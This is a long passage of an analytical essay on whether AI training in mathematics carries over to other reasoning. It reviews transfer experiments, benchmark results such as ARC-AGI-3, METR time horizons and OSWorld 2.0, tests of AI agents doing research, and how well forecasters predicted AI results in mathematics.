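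Some of the models were trained by reinforcement learning and others by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to reproduce worked solutions, usually from a stronger model. In the results Huan and colleagues list, all nine fine-tuned models got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models improved at them.

Of the 15 models listed in the paper, 14 improved at other kinds of reasoning. The abstract's claim that most models that succeed at mathematics fail to transfer their gains to other domains is therefore true only of tasks that need little reasoning.

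These models differ in many ways besides the training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a set of 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions to the problems, and another learned by reinforcement learning on the final answers. The average scores, in per cent, were:

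| | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind this figure average 51.0.)

The fine-tuned model picked up habits that were useless outside mathematics. When the researchers asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, it filled its answer with words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", as if it were working through a hard problem. In that answer, 158 tokens had a different rank in the base model's predictions, compared with 14 for the reinforcement-learning model. Reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own attempts, so it is likely to change the model's writing less.

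The experiment is good evidence that training on mathematics alone can improve other reasoning, but the index overstates the improvement. Most of the average gain comes from the planning benchmark, ACPBench, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%. The questions are multiple choice, and random guessing would beat 10.7% unless each had more than nine options. The base model was probably failing to give answers in a form the marking program could read, so some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. The published index for this model is 79.6, but recalculating it without ACPBench gives about 15.

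The index can also be large because the gain in mathematics is small. Another fine-tuned version, trained on shorter solutions, had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning even though it got worse at both coding and medicine. The individual scores are more informative. With reinforcement learning, the score in graduate-level science rose from 42.6% to 57.7% and the score in coding from 29.7% to 40.6%. The base model had already done reasonably well on both.

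### Which kinds of mathematical training carry over?

Zhou and colleagues tested more methods, using five mathematical benchmarks and eight general ones that covered logic, science, common sense and other subjects. They compared each model with a similar one without the extra mathematical training. For the strongest models, they kept only the harder general benchmarks and added some coding tests.

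| Training | Model | General tests on which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on mathematical text | DeepSeekMath | 6 of 8 |
| More pretraining on mathematical text | Rho-Math | 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on science and mathematics questions | MAmmoTH2 | 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on short mathematical solutions | Two versions of Mistral-7B | 2 of 8 each |
| Fine-tuning on long solutions | LIMO | 6 of 6 |
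| Fine-tuning on long solutions | s1.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Four SimpleRL models | 13 of 16 comparisons |

Training on short solutions improved performance in mathematics but little else. One version of Mistral-7B went from 40.7% to 72.4% on GSM8K but got worse on six of the eight general tests. Judging by GSM8K alone, we would badly overestimate how much its reasoning had improved.

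The LIMO model learned from just 817 mathematics problems, with long solutions that include checks and alternative approaches. Its score on logic-grid puzzles rose from 26.4% to 44.5%. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions in ordinary language, its score rose from 65.4% to 73.1%, and its average answer grew from about 400 tokens to 2,300.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the length of the solutions mattered by having another model shorten those used to train s1.1. After training on the shortened solutions to the same problems, the model did worse on five of the six general tests than it had before training. So the mathematical content alone can't explain LIMO's success. LIMO seems to have learned to work for longer and check itself, which also helps with logic puzzles.

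This can be reconciled with the finding that fine-tuning damages a model's other abilities. Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO and found that it improved on other reasoning. It got slightly worse only on tasks that need little reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues mostly left out. Long, self-critical answers may make a model better at puzzles but worse at simple requests.

### Why the same training can help one model and harm another

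*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the experiment with nearly the same mathematics problems, applying reinforcement learning to the same Qwen model and to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so it may have had less to gain from learning how to present its answers.

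Cheng and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They treat a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning on mathematics favours the strategies that work there and suppresses the rest, but preserves the model's existing preferences among those that survive. If the model always carries out a suitable strategy correctly, its chance of success on a new task after training is:

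(original probability of strategies that are both favoured and suitable) / (original probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose, also with invented numbers, that a model uses strategy A 50% of the time on a planning problem, B 30% and C 20%, and that mathematical training leaves only A and B. If only B works, the model's success rate rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. If only C works, it falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help or harm, depending on which strategy works on the new task and how often the model used each strategy before. The theory makes strong simplifying assumptions, but it fits the mixed results.

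The models' answers also give it some support. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from the Qwen model to each of 240 questions, both before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that was missing from the earlier 16, but these strategies were not necessarily new to the model, because a strategy it used 5% of the time before training would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

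If reinforcement learning mainly selects from what a model can already do, a better first answer doesn't mean the model can solve a wider range of problems. Cheng and colleagues often found that training raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. One exception was BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, where the Qwen model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

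### Mathematics may be unusually easy to improve

Training on other subjects can also improve a model's mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on each of four subjects separately. Its score on a selection of MATH problems rose by about 20 percentage points whichever subject it trained on, although puzzles helped least. Its logic and puzzle scores barely changed when it trained on anything other than logic or puzzles.

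This weakens the case for using mathematics as a proxy for other reasoning, at least in small models. If almost any training raises the mathematics score, we can infer little from a rise about which other abilities have improved, and logical reasoning may not have changed at all.

Other experiments on small models have found modest effects outside mathematics. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics left a model's other skills fairly well balanced but improved them little. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), models trained this way kept or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and coding. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), changing how a small model was rewarded for mathematical answers raised its score on graduate-level science from 28.3% to 30.9%. That experiment compares two kinds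 of mathematical training, so it doesn't show how much either helped.

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) found no useful transfer between mathematics and coding in either direction. The models it tested had different amounts of pretraining before fine-tuning, and some had no general language pretraining. Those models had few existing skills for mathematical training to bring out, which may partly explain the lack of transfer.

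### What carries over from one problem to another?

Some of the best-controlled evidence concerns transfer within mathematics. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, built a set of 2,000 problems covering two topics, probability and combinatorics, and two methods of solution. One method was finding an invariant, a quantity that stays the same, as in the proof for Problem 1 of the 2026 Olympiad. The other was double counting, which means counting the same collection in two ways and comparing the results.

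The researchers trained a model on 450 problems from one of the four combinations and tested it on the others. For example, a model tested on probability problems that use invariants could have been trained on combinatorics problems that use invariants, which share the method, or on probability problems that use double counting, which share the topic. They tested on each combination in turn, so one particularly good set of training problems couldn't explain the overall result.

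In every comparison, training on problems that shared the test problems' method helped more than training on problems that shared their topic, by an average of 10.8 percentage points across five base models. The average advantage was 14.3 points in a second set with different topics and methods. The same-topic problems helped less even though they were worded more like the test problems, and they made one model worse than it was without training. The models therefore learned something more useful than which words go with which answers.

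If this pattern extends beyond mathematics, an Olympiad-trained model should do best at tasks that need the same methods, such as breaking a problem into cases or looking for a counterexample. It would gain less in intellectual work that needs different methods. But Goudarzi and colleagues tested only mathematics, used models with four to eight billion parameters, and relied on language models to write and classify the problems.

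*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, August 2026) found that training small models on mathematics alone also improved their coding. Each small "student" model attempted mathematics problems, and a "teacher" model scored each token of its answers. The student's coding approached the teacher's level when both came from the same base model, but otherwise improved much less. Problems that the teacher never solved were as useful as those it always solved, so the student must have been learning the teacher's way of working rather than particular answers.

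This doesn't show that practising mathematics creates coding skill, because the teachers could already write code. While training on mathematics, a student may have picked up its teacher's general habits, including those useful for coding. Li and colleagues found that students pick up bad habits in the same way. When the teacher was worse at science than the student, training on mathematics lowered the student's science score.

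### From small open models to frontier systems

The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Researchers use small models because they are cheap to train, and open models so that they can change the mathematical training while keeping everything else the same. Outsiders can't do this with the systems that earn full marks at the Olympiad.

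Studies of small models show that training in mathematics can improve other kinds of reasoning, but doesn't always. It improved coding, science and logic in several experiments, while some models got worse at other tasks as their mathematics improved.

We can't infer from these experiments how much transfer to expect in a frontier system. Larger models have learned more during pretraining, so mathematical training might bring out more existing skills in them, but the results so far show no clear trend with size. Huan and colleagues tested three Qwen models from the same SimpleRL project, and their index for other reasoning was 93.7 with 1.5 billion parameters, 10.0 with 7 billion and 59.9 with 14 billion.

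The evidence from large models is mixed, and it doesn't come from controlled experiments. The improvement in o1's legal reasoning suggests that some skill carries over from mathematics, while DeepSeek-R1's slow progress in software engineering suggests that the carryover is limited. Both models also trained on other subjects, so neither example shows what mathematics alone contributed.

The same problem affects OpenAI's claim that it won its 2025 medal with a general-purpose method. A general method can work in many subjects because the developer applies it to each one, even if practice in one subject does little for the rest. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics, their model got better at coding but not at everything else. Opus 5's skill at programming may likewise come more from training in programming than from its mathematics.

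The transfer experiments also provide little evidence about work that a program can't mark, because nearly all their tests have answer keys, even those in science, medicine and logic. Only the developers of a frontier model could run the equivalent experiment on it. They would train one copy with the mathematics and one without, then ask experts to compare the two copies' work in subjects without answer keys.

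## What do systems that solve these problems still do badly?

Outsiders can test finished frontier models on other kinds of work, where results are uneven. Systems from the same companies that announce proofs of famous conjectures have mishandled long office tasks and written research papers that experts rejected. Researchers often use the term "jaggedness" for this mix of very strong performance on some tasks and weak performance on others that people find easy.

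Critics who say that mathematics is too narrow a test should be able to name a task outside mathematics that these systems can't do. The dates of the tests matter because newer systems no longer fail in several well-known ways.

### The older studies of brittleness

The best-known critical studies of 2024 and 2025 claimed that models were bad at reasoning itself, even on simple problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., Apple, 2024) changed the names and numbers in questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Scores varied from one version to the next and mostly fell. The paper also tested questions with added details that didn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and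 answered 185.

For the strongest models, changing the names and numbers lowered scores so little that the drop could have been noise. The kiwi result, in which an irrelevant detail misled models, is harder to dismiss. People can also be misled by irrelevant details, especially in an exam, where they expect every number to have a purpose, but the study didn't test people on the same questions.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could make larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs grew. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, though they had not reached their output limit.

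Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test was partly at fault. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, and the models had to write out every one. Some versions of another puzzle, about pairs of people crossing a river, had no solution, and the researchers still counted the models' attempts as failures. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the Hanoi moves, the models did well. He later said that he had started the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. His objections also can't explain all the failures, because one model that could solve a Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves failed a river crossing that takes only 11.

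Newer models do much better on this kind of task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The tasks included puzzles, look-ups that take several steps, and the Sally-Anne test, in which the solver must predict what someone with a false belief will do. Astra came close to the maximum score. The testers roughly estimate that it succeeds half the time, with no written steps, on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. They had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

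That test didn't include the Apple puzzles. But a model that can do this much without notes, and write long proofs with notes, is evidence against the claim that reasoning models collapse after a modest number of steps. The better objections today concern abilities that mathematics problems don't test.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

An Olympiad contestant knows what the problem is and what counts as a solution, but a player of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gets turn-based games with no instructions. The player must discover what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve all of the games. The series grew out of Chollet's ARC puzzles. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is similar to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

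When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In July, Opus 5, the model that got full marks at the Olympiad, scored 30.16%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another.

The two versions use different harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models. It doesn't keep the model's reasoning between requests, so the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the earlier part of the conversation when it gets too long.

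| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. It also corrects a comparison it had published between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

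Sol's low score had puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving and compressing the model's reasoning was enough to triple its results. With those changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' harness. If this vendor's figure is right, Opus 5's 30% in July was due more to poor memory between moves than to an inability to learn the games.

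It is debatable which version is fairer. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that can't is at a disadvantage. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill. Even in the standard harness, the best score rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months, so these systems can now learn at least some unfamiliar games.

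They can also learn quickly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. But this measure includes only actions taken in the game, and Chollet would also count earlier training.

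ARC Prize says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and it said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Unlike most situations in life, the games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect.

### Reliability over long tasks

An Olympiad problem takes a person an hour or two. The research organisation METR measures how well AI systems handle longer tasks, mostly in software, by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and then giving the same tasks to models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a five-hour horizon may itself finish a five-hour task in minutes.

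METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. For a task that takes people time t, the curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

H is the 50% horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.58. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would be 95% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

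How much unreliability matters depends on who checks the work. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate is transformative for a programmer who checks every result and discards the bad ones, but a disaster when the output goes straight to a customer. Commercial use without supervision would need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. Mathematics is like the programmer's case, because OpenAI could discard its model's failed attempts and a computer could check any proof written in Lean.

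METR's time horizons are growing fast at both the 50% and 80% success levels. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, and METR could establish only that its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few hard tasks to measure it more precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR changed its set in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026).

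METR added much longer tasks in November in the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relaying an account in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

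Results from everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from the same month, estimates how often coding agents complete the company's internal tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably nearer three hours than a week. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

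In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes a correction for unclear or impossible requests. He estimates that METR's chart would imply task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from how METR defines its times, which are for a generally skilled programmer. Someone who knows the particular code might be up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The rest may come from the messiness of real work. Even in METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, though the models in that study are now old.

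### Judging what makes good research

Proofs rarely settle research questions outside mathematics. A scientist has to decide what evidence would answer her question and notice when she has answered a less interesting one instead.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing for experiments, and web access. It couldn't look up the findings, because they weren't online.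 The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

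The agents started with sensible ideas, much like those in the original papers, but gave up on them too soon. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few possible signals on small datasets. When these failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

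The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including one of their own that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to design better experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the reviewers had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. Neither model was the strongest available by the autumn.

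Some AI-written papers have passed peer review, but this is limited evidence of research ability. In 2025 a workshop accepted a paper by a system from the company Sakana, and a major language conference accepted one by a system called Zochi, with some human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

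Models also did badly on newer tasks that require judgement in METR's November report, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

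An earlier sign of this came from the natural sciences, where OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, on expert-written questions in physics, chemistry and biology. It scored 77% on Olympiad-style questions and 25% on questions that resembled research. This is fairly direct evidence that contest skill does not imply research skill, at least for that generation of models.

### Ordinary work on a computer

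Many office jobs need little advanced reasoning but a lot of attention. In June 2026, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* introduced 108 computer tasks like this, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank's website, and find an employee detail in an old report. During the task, a new email changes what the agent should do. The agent also has to ask the user about a conflict in the records.

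The best system, Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking, completed 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed about 13%. On an earlier version of the benchmark, in which a typical task takes a person two minutes, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%.

The agents could click, type and write code well enough, but they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% when the testers gave partial credit, so it often did much of a task without finishing it properly. Some of the tasks the agents failed were easy for people.

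These failures are stronger evidence against general ability than the lack of a specialist skill would be. A person who can follow a fifty-page proof can normally also remember that the boss asked for the claim in euros. In a mathematical problem, however hard, the conditions are all stated at the start and don't change.

The scores will probably date quickly, though. They predate Opus 5 and Astra, which OpenAI calls the world's best computer-use model. The harness may also affect the scores. Most of the official results come from agents that work only through the screen, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that can also run text commands on the same machine.

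### Driving and robots

Elon Musk said the Riemann proof showed that superintelligence had arrived. On 22 November, Yann LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", because there was still no level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while the companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

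NDTV quotes one person who replied to LeCun that the 17-year-old had really had 17 years of training. This is a fair point, since a learner driver already knows how to see, steer her own body and guess what a pedestrian will do. But 17 years is only about 100,000 waking hours, so by LeCun's figures the cars have still had more than ten thousand times as much training.

Another critic said that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers and that the label "level 5" was irrelevant. This is compatible with LeCun's claim, because LeCun is talking about breadth and the critic about skill within a limited area. A car could be safer than a human driver on the roads where it operates and still be unable to cope with an unfamiliar mountain track that a person would manage on the first attempt.

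The third said that LeCun sounded like people in 2024 who mocked ChatGPT because it couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". LeCun's earlier prediction about the object on the table was wrong in this way. That is a reason to doubt that today's failures are permanent, but the systems still have them today.

LeCun's reply is a good answer to Musk, who inferred superintelligence from one theorem. It is a weaker answer to a claim of AGI, because several of the main definitions leave out physical skills. Self-driving cars also run different software from Claude, the model that helped with the Riemann hypothesis, so a car's driving errors are weak evidence about how well Claude reasons.

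### Does progress depend on a quick check?

Two of these weaknesses have shrunk quickly, since Astra can learn new games and the time horizons keep growing. Both involve tasks that a program can score, and developers train models on checkable answers. It is unclear whether research judgement, which nobody can check quickly, will improve as fast as mathematics did.

80,000 Hours argues that AI is also improving rapidly at long, ill-defined work, though from a lower base. Training on business strategy or writing still gives some signal, but it takes longer and costs more. Recognising a good strategy is also easier than thinking of one, so AI systems could grade each other's attempts and developers could train on the grades. However, 80,000 Hours accepts that AI might never overcome its problems with this kind of work, and might remain a tool, though a much better one.

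OpenAI's internal figures give the optimistic view some support. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. Naam objects that the length of tasks completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly in the company's figures from June to October than METR's trend would imply, and concludes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. These findings are compatible, because an agent that succeeds on a third of long tasks may still make frequent mistakes on short ones.

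The plan to let AI systems grade each other depends on how good the graders are. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers rejected bad papers for roughly the right reasons, so Kirgis and colleagues think such reviewers might be useful for training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that AI graders aren't ready for work whose standards are hard to state. They have done better with written proofs.

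Systems can also do badly on tasks where results are quick to check. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Anyone can measure the result. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to improve the record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, when each 1% gained by people cost roughly $2,500 in labour. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable but that many weren't very original. Earlier contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, so there may have been few easy gains left. Each attempt also costs far more to check than an answer to a mathematics problem.

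MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* contrasts two ways AI could take over human work. In a "crashing wave", systems go within a few years from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually across many tasks. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was a crashing wave that took six months, while OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks look more like a rising tide.

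If the lack of an automatic check is what holds these systems back, scores on OSWorld 2.0 should soon rise as they did on ARC-AGI-3, because a program marks most of each task and developers can train on large numbers of similar ones. Research judgement should improve much more slowly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5. If the original authors start to accept the results, it will be hard to argue that AI systems can master only what a computer can mark.

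## How well did forecasters foresee the mathematics results?

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 29 years after that deadline. It is less clear when the theorem prediction came true. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but this result was minor compared with the Navier–Stokes proof, which came 58 years after the deadline.

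Forecasters in this decade have mostly made the opposite mistake. In 2020, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should do the same at proving theorems by 2030. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a researcher recalls that colleagues took this for a joke because it relied on two data points, but thinks the estimate now looks too cautious. A forecast based on so little evidence could also be right by luck. Forecasts with a number and a closing date are more informative because other people can score them.

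### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had helped create the MATH dataset, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for June 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high.

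The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). In less than a year, models had made progress that the forecasters expected to take nearly four years. Many of the forecasters had considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which may explain some of the overconfidence. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave models roughly a one in four chance of beating 50.3% by 2026, and models reached that score in 2022.

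The closing date also made a large difference. Google's model Minerva set the record on the day the question closed, raising it from about 7% to 50%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A score from one day doesn't show whether a forecaster misjudged the pace of progress or the date of a sudden jump.

Some forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt published his own forecast in July 2022, and it was slightly higher than the June 2023 result of 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranks himself level with the crowd on Metaculus, followed by AI experts and then superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of predicting events. When the superforecasters made their first forecasts in one tournament, around July 2022, they apparently did not allow for Minerva and gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would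 be above 55% in 2024.

### A gold medal by 2025

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how likely an AI system was to win IMO gold by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano gave a 4% chance that a system would solve the hardest problem in one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He published the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

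He later agreed to concede if there was a credible public announcement of enough fully correct solutions, according to a copy of the prediction market on the bet, Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The five solutions of 2025 were enough, and he confirmed that he had lost. But Yudkowsky had also thought the medal unlikely, with a forecast of 16%.

Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was more accurate. The hardest problem by his rule was Problem 3 in 2024 and Problem 6 in 2025, and the medal-winning systems solved neither. The first perfect scores came in 2026, a year after the forecast's deadline.

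He had also explained that a system might win gold without solving anything very hard, because it would have four contests to try and one of them was fairly likely to have an easy paper. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition cited 2015, when a specialised program might have scored 35 points without coming close to solving the combinatorics problem at the end. The 2025 results were much like this, except that the systems were language models rather than specialised programs.

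In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities participants gave to four AI results that later happened. These include results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY, which tests how well a model understands long passages.

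| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Language models produced all four results, so anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get several of the questions wrong together. The tournament is therefore better evidence of one or two mistakes than of four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500, but those figures would be right only if the results were independent.

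### Research-level problems

By 2025, some people had adjusted their expectations. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey about AI progress, and their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score in December was 40%. The result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* These people were hardly typical, since half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2030. The survey's organisers had recruited most of them through social media and an AI newsletter.

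In August 2025, Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He doesn't specify whether he meant the main set of problems or Tier 4, but progress was faster than he forecast on either. Models had passed 32% on the main set by the end of 2025, and GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4 in September 2026, about four years earlier than he forecast. Todd had argued that the new training method had much further to go, but he writes that the pace surprised even him.

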